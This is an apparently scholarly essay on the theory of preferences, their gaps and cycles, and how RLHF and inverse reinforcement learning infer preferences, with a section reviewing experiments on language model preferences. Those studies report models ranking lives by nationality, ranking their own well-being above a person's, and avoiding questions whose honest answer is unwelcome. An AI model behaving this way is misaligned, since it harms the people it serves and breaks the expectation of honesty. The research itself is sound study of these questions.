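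Even a flawless money-pump argument of this kind would rule out only cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, but has no preference between *A* and *C*, also violates transitivity, but the dealer can't offer her a full circle of trades in which she always prefers what she gets to what she gives up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two other arguments for transitivity. Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what numbers for length meant, and he thought the same was true of "preferred to". The other argument is that preferences should guide choice. If the collector can take only one of the three stamps, she will prefer another to whichever one she takes. Critics reply that some preferences, such as those about who wins a lottery, are real without guiding any choice. That is a fair defense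 of the collector, but it doesn't much help an assistant that has to pick a stamp for her.

### One more grain, one more video

People can violate transitivity without seeming foolish. Suppose a woman who likes her coffee unsweetened is offered 1,000 cups, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first because the last has 999 grains of sugar.

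This violation is fairly harmless, because her strict preferences never form a circle. A utility function can still represent them with a small change: she prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when *u*(*X*) − *u*(*Y*) > *δ*, where *δ* is the largest difference she fails to notice. If *δ* is 50 grains, she prefers the unsweetened cup to one with 51 grains but not to one with 50.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from a 1990 paper, is harder to accommodate. He has a device in his body with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Each advance makes a negligible difference to his pain, so he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. At 1,000 he has ten million dollars, but he is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all up to return to 0, so he also prefers 0 to 1,000.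 Unlike the stamp collector, he gets paid for every step, but he still ends up at a setting he likes less than the one he started from.

Ana's evenings may be similar. She loses hardly any sleep by watching one more short video, and each time she would rather watch it than not. But at three in the morning she would rather have gone to bed at eleven. An assistant that satisfied each preference as it arose would keep playing videos. To do better, it would have to choose a stopping point, and at any such point Ana would prefer one more video.

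Unnoticed differences can also produce a cycle among three options. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone compares three boxes, each containing a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ornament is noticeably nicer and she can't tell which box has the nicer green or blue one. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ornament, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Her preferences form a cycle like the stamp collector's, even though nothing is wrong with her eyesight or her taste.

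### Two careers and a pay rise

Some gaps in a person's preferences exist because she hasn't thought about the question, and thinking about it would fill them. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing determines which. Some may be impossible to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

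Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or her preferences may not rank them at all. These cases are easy to confuse, and philosophers separate them with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, an example that Johan Gustafsson discusses in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016). She prefers neither career to the other. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one should make her prefer it. The law firm now offers £500 a year more. She prefers the law job with the extra £500 to the same job without it, but she still doesn't prefer the better-paid job to the clarinet career. So she wasn't indifferent, and her preferences leave the two careers unranked.

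The argument works only if indifference carries over, and with the coffee cups it didn't. Perhaps the woman does value both careers on one scale but notices only differences above a fixed size, *δ*, and the clarinet is too close to both law jobs for her to notice a difference. We can test this by adding a second £500 to the law salary. Two noticeable steps add up to more than 2*δ*, so the clarinet would have to be noticeably worse than the best-paid law job or noticeably better than the worst-paid. If she prefers each salary to the one below it and still can't rank any of the three law jobs against the clarinet, a fixed margin doesn't explain her hesitation. The second £500 probably wouldn't settle the choice for many people in her position.

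Another reply is that her preferences are indeterminate, which Gustafsson's article distinguishes from their being incomplete. If they are incomplete, it is false that she prefers either career and false that she is indifferent. If they are indeterminate, there is no fact about whether she prefers one career, prefers the other or is indifferent, much as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Gustafsson argues that the difference matters to the money-pump argument for transitivity. It matters less to someone advising her on the choice, who can't infer a ranking of the careers in either case.

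Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang disagree about what the small improvement shows. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz takes it as the mark of incommensurability. On his view, neither career is better, they are not equally good, and there is no further fact about how they compare. She can rationally choose either. Chang argues that the careers can still be comparable, because two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

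Chang's argument starts with Mozart and a terrible sculptor, who are comparable because Mozart is plainly more creative. Chang then imagines the sculptor improving in small steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, even though neither is more creative and a slight improvement to Michelangelo would not make him more creative than Mozart. The claim about small steps is the weak point, because the same reasoning would show that if each coffee in a series tastes like the next, the first tastes like the last.

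Raz and Chang are writing about which option is better, and a gap in that ranking is a gap in preference only if preferences are judgements, as Hausman thinks. The woman would choose something if she had to, so on the dispositional account a gap would have to show up in her behaviour in some other way, such as a choice that changes from one day to the next or a willingness to let somebody else choose.

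### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had 55 participants in Maastricht each make 21 decisions between two urns containing 100 red and black balls. Participants could win €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. They knew the mix in the first urn, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, but not the mix in the second, which stayed the same. They could also avoid choosing by answering "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

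Someone who chooses red and thinks that exactly 40% of the balls in the second urn are red can be indifferent in only one decision. Someone who can say only that the share is between 33% and 47% may be unable to rank the urns when the first has 35, 40 or 45 red balls. Repeated use of the third answer therefore suggests a gap in the person's preferences. The researchers left out 20 people who had chosen a plainly worse option in the first or last decision. Of the remaining 35, 48% used the third answer at least twice. In a separate experiment with a sure €7.50 in place of the second urn, only 10% did, which makes it unlikely that the first group were just making mistakes.

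A person with complete preferences might also like tossing a coin, because it spreads her risk between the two urns. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this in a further experiment. About half of the participants with the odd pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest in a way that fitted both. So incompleteness is the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants. However, the samples were small, and participants ticked an answer indicating that they were indifferent. The gaps in their preferences came from not knowing the odds, whereas the woman with two careers might know all the odds and still be unable to decide.

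Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they had no ranking. Their 639 main participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was. In 50 of the questions, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. In another 50, they saw the same pairs and had to pick one. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from the first set of questions and then choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would ignore any question they had answered with "I don't know".

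Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they gave that answer in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have distinguished not knowing from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report indifference when the gambles were similar and a preference gap when the gambles were very different, much as with the two careers.

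Uncertainty about the odds doesn't explain most of these gaps. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. Among new participants who were given the exact odds, 37% reported a gap. In a harder version, with some payments hidden or written as awkward sums, 76% did.

Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. About 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people reported when they could decline to rank. Counting violations that involved indifference raised the second figure to 3.3%, so the effect may be small.

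Nielsen and Rigotti also report that 98% of participants had incomplete preferences if one counts reversals, where someone ranks one gamble higher and then picks the other when forced. This figure deserves little weight because people reversed 14% of their strict preferences, and anyone who made random mistakes that often would almost certainly make at least one in 50 questions. Reversals were also more common on questions where other people more often said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8. This is stronger evidence of incompleteness, but a question that is merely difficult could cause both responses.

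The researchers conclude that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments like theirs. That seems right for small sums of money, but it would be rash to assume the same about careers, where people have to compare things far less alike than $14 and $9.

### Whether gaps are irrational

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to do without completeness, which he thought was false of real people and hard to accept as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments*, claiming that there are compelling money-pump arguments for it, as well as for transitivity and independence. He makes a weaker claim for continuity.

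The simplest money pump against incomplete preferences needs two trades. The woman has the law job with the extra £500. Someone offers her the clarinet job instead, and since she doesn't prefer the job she has, she may accept. Then someone offers her the law job without the £500. She doesn't prefer the clarinet job to that either, so she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with a job she likes less than the one she started with.

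This pump is weaker than the stamp dealer's because the collector wants to make every trade, while the woman is only permitted to make hers. She could refuse to trade unless she prefers what is on offer. But if she starts with the lower-paid law job and can reach the higher-paid one only by first switching to the clarinet, she will never get there.

Elliott Thornley offers a better defence in *There are no coherence theorems*. He stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. One is that a person's earlier choices shouldn't affect what she may choose now. Thornley proposes that she never take an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the law job with the £500, she won't accept the law job without it. This rule never makes her act against a preference, since she has no preference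 between the clarinet and either law job.

Some critics object that this amounts to acquiring a preference for the clarinet. She certainly acts as if she had one now. But if she had faced the same choice without first turning down the better law job, the rule would have let her choose either option, so it is her past choice that limits what she may do now. A person who says "I gave up more than that to play the clarinet" doesn't sound irrational. Thornley's rule seems enough to show that gaps needn't lead to losses, as long as she remembers what she has turned down.

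### More than one utility function

A single utility function can't represent a gap in someone's preferences, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) instead gives each option a lower and an upper utility, and applies the method to voting in Ohio's 2018 elections. In such models, a person prefers *X* to *Y* only if the lower utility of *X* is above the upper utility of *Y*. This works for the woman's choice if the clarinet's range is wide enough to contain the utilities of the law job at all the salaries.

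Ranges can't represent her preferences if the orchestra can offer a rise too. Suppose she stays undecided when either job pays £500 more. She prefers the better-paid version of each job, so its range must lie wholly above the range for the worse-paid version. But any arrangement of the four ranges that does this also puts the better-paid version of one job wholly above the worse-paid version of the other. She would then have to prefer the first to the second, when in fact she is undecided between them.

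A multi-utility representation avoids this by using a whole set *U* of utility functions:

*X* is preferred to *Y* exactly when *u*(*X*) > *u*(*Y*) for every *u* in *U*.

For gambles, expected utilities replace *u*(*X*) and *u*(*Y*). If gaps in the preferences come from not knowing the odds, we also need a set of probabilities, and *X* must have the higher expected utility under all of them. The table uses invented numbers, with one utility function giving more weight to security and the other to music.

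| Option | *u*₁ (security) | *u*₂ (music) |
|---|---|---|
| Law with £500 more | 9 | 4 |
| Law | 8 | 3 |
| Clarinet with £500 more | 5 | 8 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 7 |
| Call centre | 3 | 2 |

Both functions rank each career higher with the £500 than without it, and both rank the call centre last. They differ on every comparison between law and the clarinet, so those pairs remain unranked. An assistant with this table could confidently discard the call centre's letter, but it could not use the table to choose between law and the clarinet.

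### What an assistant could do in a gap

The assistant could ask the woman what she prefers. Asking is clearly right if she has a ranking that the assistant doesn't know, or if she could find one by thinking. If she has no ranking to find, the question may only get her to produce an answer. Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that the assistant should at least let her say that she doesn't know.

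The assistant could also pick a career for her. She considers neither career worse, so her preferences would give her no grounds for complaint, although she might reasonably object to a machine making that choice. Picking seems fine for smaller matters, as long as the assistant keeps track of what it has already turned down for her. Otherwise it could move her from the better law job to the worse one in two steps. Kaivanto (2016) argues that a suitable procedure can have a better-than-even chance of picking the option that turns out to have the higher utility.

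Keeping options open is often sensible, and some people will pay to do it. Nielsen and Rigotti report that when Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let people pay a small cost to postpone choosing between headsets, 35% did so, and choices were more consistent than when people had to decide at once. But waiting can also rule out one of the options. If Ana has no ranking between an hour's sleep and an hour to herself, and an assistant postpones the question past midnight, she has already lost the hour's sleep.

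The last possibility is to impose a trade-off, for example by averaging the two columns of the table. Law and the clarinet then both score 5.5, and law with the £500 scores 6.5. This turns the gap in her preferences into an exact tie, so an extra £500 a year is enough to settle her choice of career. With slightly more weight on music, the clarinet would have won, but nothing in her preferences supports one set of weights over another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that standard methods for learning what people want assume complete preferences in this way, and suggest using ranges or lists of utilities instead. A reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs, likewise gives each output one number.

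Russell's second principle doesn't solve this problem. A machine uncertain which of the two functions was hers would give each a probability and compare the options by their average scores, so its probabilities would serve as the weights. That makes sense if only one of the functions is hers and the machine doesn't know which. If she has both, averaging still picks an option, even though there is no right answer for the machine to be uncertain about.

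## A test of the definitions: do language models have preferences?

Language models are a better test of what "preference" means than Ana is, because everyone agrees that she has preferences of some kind. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further to behave as an assistant. It answers when researchers ask it to choose, but it is unclear whether anything behind the answer deserves to be called a preference.

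### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected the best-known evidence. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, requiring a single letter as the reply. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

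They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome's utility varies at random around an average, *μ*, with a variance, *σ*². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] ),

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With invented numbers, if *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the distance is one standard deviation and the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's answers and used them to predict the rest. If a model answered at random, the predictions would fail.

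The predictions got better as models got more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad exam. More capable models also produced fewer cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed value systems.

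The most alarming results concern trade-offs between lives. The researchers had models compare different numbers of lives from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The exchange rate between two things is the ratio of the quantities at which their utility curves give equal utility. The exchange rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were about ten American lives to one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the same model may answer that it favours no nationality when asked directly.

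### What the format contributes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing GPT-4o to choose. They had it compare every pair of 11 countries on two scales. The first had four answers, each favouring one country, and GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. The second added the answer "No preference", which GPT-4o chose for every pair.

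Forced choice could turn indifference into an apparent preference. A model with no preference must still produce a letter, and a faint association with a country's name may determine which one. If that association favors the same country each time, the answers look like a ranking. But this doesn't fully explain the ten-to-one rate. If GPT-4o were only breaking ties between one American life and one Japanese life, a second American life should be enough to change its answer, just as a small pay rise should settle a choice between two careers that someone values equally. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not compute exchange rates, so their study doesn't explain that figure. Training may also have taught GPT-4o that "No preference" is the proper thing to say about nationality. In both studies, though, the ranking appeared only when GPT-4o couldn't decline to give one.

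Order effects can also mimic preference. Some models tend to pick the first option whatever it is, so if researchers always put *x* first, those models will seem to prefer *x*. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They argue that such a model is expressing indifference in a format that doesn't offer that answer, because averaging makes their utility functions predict much better. The improvement shows that averaging removes something unrelated to the outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent, since a model that couldn't rank the two outcomes at all might also answer "A" every time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar check on the probabilities that a model gives each label. An indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should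 split its probability equally between the two labels.

The evidence on how much wording affects models' answers seems contradictory. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings GPT-4o and its smaller version gave hardly changed when the questions were translated into six other languages, contained typing errors or followed long programming logs. Khan and colleagues tested five leading models on 180 opinion questions and found large shifts when they just reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. When the models rated pairs of cover letters, asking them for reasons first clearly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

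Both findings can be right, because a model can have a very stable ranking overall and still give unreliable answers to close comparisons. A model that prefers a horse to an asteroid impact should do so under almost any wording, and large differences like that mostly determine the correlation across a varied list. The cover letters were a close comparison because they had the same content and differed only in tone.

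### Choices with something at stake

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, since the model's choice of letter had no consequences for it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models endorse in the abstract with their decisions in concrete scenarios, and treats those decisions as revealed preferences. This use of the term is doubtful, because a model that reads about a runaway trolley has no reason to think it is controlling one.

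Even this gap between principle and decision depends heavily on the answer format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to decide what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, had to pick one option in both tasks, its two value rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" while comparing the values, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forced choice had apparently mixed weak preferences with strong ones, making Llama look less consistent than it was. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models. This result deserves less weight because the researchers discarded the neutral answers, and some models gave almost nothing else.

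In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task. For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 items or 10 to 80 items or 160. The models picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing funny meanings for acronyms. This difference was greater in more capable models. When choosing which of two questions to answer, the models strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

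Nearly all of the models liked "leisure" questions best. The researchers created these questions by letting models write whatever they wanted, then working out which questions would prompt similar writing. The result is evidence of a tendency that shows up both in free writing and in choices. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model helped write the leisure questions while people wrote the alternatives, so better prose may explain part of the result.

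Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles on the questions (a correlation of −0.67). For a separate set of occupational tasks, the relationship largely disappeared (−0.25, from 13 models) once they left out models with a strong bias towards one position. They prefer the full results because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. So a bias that Mazeika and colleagues count as indifference can count as incoherence here, and a model with that bias may have no ranking of the tasks.

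Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models would give up points to avoid a penalty or gain a reward. They told models to maximise points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and warned that choosing 3 would also bring a consequence such as shutdown or deletion, at a stated intensity. In another version, choosing 2 earned free time. They tested eight models with six consequences, and in 26 of the 48 combinations the choices showed no detectable trade-off. They classed only about a tenth of the combinations as coherent. These results are weak evidence that the models lack preferences, because a model that always takes three points is consistent and is doing what the prompt told it to. It may also have no reason to believe the threat.

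Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, devised a better test. They first repeated the pairwise method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out answers. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged pairs of pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for. The table shows how often the piece written for the high-ranked outcome won, excluding ties.

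| Versions compared | First version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, so they had room to improve, but they did not do detectably better for outcomes they preferred than for outcomes they ranked low, or for no outcome at all. The comparison with no outcome matters because many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, and a person might work just as hard for those. Harmful outcomes did affect quality, though Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

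*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a mismatch. It fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff.

### Copying and acting a part

A model trained on human text and human comparisons might give orderly answers because it reproduces an orderly pattern. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), language models learned that people had chosen, for example, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, in two invented currencies. This choice doesn't show which currency people like, since 28 is more than 26. The models still strongly favoured options in the currency people had chosen, and ChatGPT-4o inferred every time that people preferred it. The models copied less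 when copying cost more. So if responding to incentives is the mark of a preference, as Guala suggests, some copying also counts as a preference.

Mazeika and colleagues give further reasons for caution. They found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggest that this is because their training text overlaps. They also had a model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A model can evidently produce very different rankings on request, so fitting a utility function to its answers doesn't establish that the ranking is its own.

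In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of two models to predict the model's choice of tasks from its internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that followed the model's preferences as prompts changed them. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, shifting the activity along this direction changed the model's choices. The same direction also predicted the choices of an evil character the model was playing, whose preferences were opposite to the assistant's, and shifting the activity along it changed those choices too. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism for choosing, but the mechanism seems to follow the preferences of whichever character the model is playing.

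### Three verdicts

A behaviourist needs only a stable pattern of choice, so many language models have preferences on this account. Khan's result, that GPT-4o picks one country when it has to and "No preference" when that option is offered, doesn't violate the Weak Axiom, because the second menu contains an option that the first lacked. But a behaviourist still has to decide what the options are. GPT-4o chose between letters, and no lives depended on its choice, so the experiments show preferences among answers rather than among lives. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by making models do the tasks. Behaviourists must also allow for what a model believes, as they must with Romeo. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) separates errors of belief from misaligned preferences by also asking models for their beliefs, but its method describes only behaviour,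 not what produces it.

If a preference is a total comparative evaluation, someone must make that evaluation. None of these experiments shows that a language model is a subject that can do so. A model's report that it finds one outcome better is weak evidence, because asking for reasons can change its ratings. Hausman can accept that a model has preferences in a looser sense, since he now applies his mentalism only to human beings.

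A functionalist asks whether the same state guides choice in many contexts. The internal direction in Gemma is evidence of such a state, at least for choices between tasks, and the aversion to tedious work is another promising case. The rankings of lives and policies are much weaker evidence, because they predict more answers of the same kind but not how hard a model works. On the dispositional account, which seemed the best of the three, we can reasonably say that some models have preferences about tasks, but it is premature to say that GPT-4o prefers Japanese lives to American ones. These experiments do not settle whether any such preferences would give a model moral standing.

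People's answers also shift with wording and format, so if that alone showed that GPT-4o had no preferences, it would show the same about people. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, for example, sometimes reversed their own rankings. But we usually have more evidence about a person than her answers to a questionnaire. Someone who says she would rather be a clarinettist may also practise for hours and turn down better-paid work. Her words and actions support one another in a way that a thousand more A-or-B answers would not. An assistant that asks Ana "sleep or videos?" could likewise check whether her answer predicts when she sets her alarm and what she complains about the next day.

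## How machines infer preferences from choices

An assistant still has to turn the evidence of what Ana says and watches into a goal. For most AI systems that learn from people's preferences, engineers fit numerical scores to the choices people make, then train the system to score highly.

### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach simulated robots to do things like backflips, which people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate. Their method has three steps, which run side by side:

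1. People watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which clip they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to score clips so that the ones people prefer tend to score higher.
3. The robot's program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between two outputs, then trains the system to score well on that model. Teaching a robot to do a backflip this way took people about an hour of comparing video clips. They had to keep comparing clips throughout training, because otherwise the robot could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead.

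The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

*P* = exp[*r*(A)] / (exp[*r*(A)] + exp[*r*(B)]) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*d*]),

where *d* is the difference *r*(A) − *r*(B). Suppose people choose A 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's score is about 1 higher than B's. A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 2 means that people choose A 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

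The reward model learns these scores by minimizing a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when someone chooses A and 1.31 when someone chooses B. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, a difference of about 1 gives the smallest total penalty. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

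*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats Bradley–Terry as the standard way to build a reward model and calls it a useful approximation. Bradley–Terry's predictions can fail. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the two score differences of 1 add up to 2, so people should choose A over C 88% of the time. The stamp collector's preferences form a circle, so they don't fit this pattern at all. The formula fits her choices best by giving all three stamps the same score, which predicts that she will choose at random, although she never hesitates.

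The scores also measure how reliably people choose one option over another, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters to them. Nearly everyone would take €11 over €10, so the difference in score would be large. The same people might split evenly between two risky operations, so the difference in score would be close to zero, even if each person cared a great deal which one they got. The standard gamble avoids this problem because people state what risks they would take to get the better outcome. RLHF doesn't collect this information, but it trains the system to maximise its average score, which treats the differences as if they had come from gambles.

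Gaps in people's preferences mostly disappear in the process. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the pairs that people couldn't compare out of the data. The reward model still scored both clips in such a pair, and so ranked them. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses the same formula and codes a tie as 0.5, but it has no label for "can't compare", so the woman choosing between law and the clarinet would have to report a tie or choose one.

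RLHF has influenced how researchers think about values in general. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles.

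These figures are a fair guide to one influential part of the field, but not to all of it. Smart and colleagues found the papers, which date from 2016 to 2024, by searching for citations of four well-known papers, including the one on backflips. Most of the four are about RLHF, so papers that cite them are likely to rely on preferences. The annotators also disagreed a lot. The article reports overall agreement of around 85%, but its figures for individual questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. They agreed 75% of the time on whether it defines values, with a kappa of 0.22. (Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but it can be misleadingly low when most papers get the same answer.) Agreement was about 85% on the questions about preferences and utility, so the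 82% and 87% are more reliable than the 79%.

### Choices with mistakes in them

The Boltzmann model extends the same idea to any number of options, and to what people do as well as what they say. It makes the probability of each choice *c* proportional to

exp[*β* × *U*(*c*)],

where *U*(*c*) is the choice's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When *β* is 0, she chooses at random. As *β* grows towards infinity, she always chooses the best option. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, she picks the better one 62% of the time if *β* is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Bradley–Terry is the case with two options and a *β* of 1.

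Choices alone reveal only the product of *β*, which measures how carefully a person chooses, and the difference in utility between the options. Someone who takes the better option 73% of the time may have a utility difference of 1 and a *β* of 1, or may care ten times as much and choose ten times as carelessly (a difference of 10 and a *β* of 0.1). An observer therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes before working out how strongly they prefer one option to another.

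The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes become rare as the stakes rise. This fits a tired shopper, who might pick up the wrong tin but probably won't buy the wrong house. It fit the people comparing clips less well, since anyone can press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, however different the clips were. Under that assumption, a 73% majority implies a score difference of 1.13 instead of 1, because some of the votes for B were slips.

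The model also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. Suppose Ana is equally likely to go to bed or to watch a cookery video. If her app adds a second, almost identical cookery video, the model gives each of the three options a probability of a third. Her chance of going to bed drops from a half to a third, which is implausible because the new video barely differs from the first.

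The most serious problem is that people's mistakes follow patterns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite framing effects, loss aversion, and the tendency to misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Random errors average out over many observations, but a mistake that someone makes every time looks exactly like a preference.

### Learning a goal by watching

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that she could be maximising. Engineers often prefer this to copying her behaviour, because a machine that has inferred her goal can pursue it in a new setting, or do it better than she does.

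Suppose Ana's assistant considers two hypotheses, that she prefers sleep to videos by 1 unit and that she prefers videos to sleep by 1 unit. It starts with even odds and assumes a *β* of 1. One night, she watches a video. The probability of that was 73% if she prefers videos and 27% if she prefers sleep, so the odds are now 2.7 to 1 that she prefers videos. Each further night of videos multiplies the odds by 2.7. After three nights they are 20 to 1, and after ten they are more than 20,000 to 1. If the late nights are a recurring lapse, the assistant has calculated correctly but become almost certain of something false.

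*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two other flaws in the plan of having a robot watch people and adopt their goals. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot may adopt a goal too literally. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. The second is that watching people go about their lives is a poor way to learn. Someone who wants a robot to make her coffee should show it where she keeps the spare beans, even though this is a waste of time if all she wants is a cup now.

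They propose an assistance game instead. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the person's reward. She knows the reward function, while the robot starts with only some idea of what is likely. At each step, both act and see what the other did. Both do better if the robot finds out what she wants, so teaching and learning don't have to be programmed in. Fern and colleagues had studied a similar problem in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the robot's environment, so she had no reason to teach.

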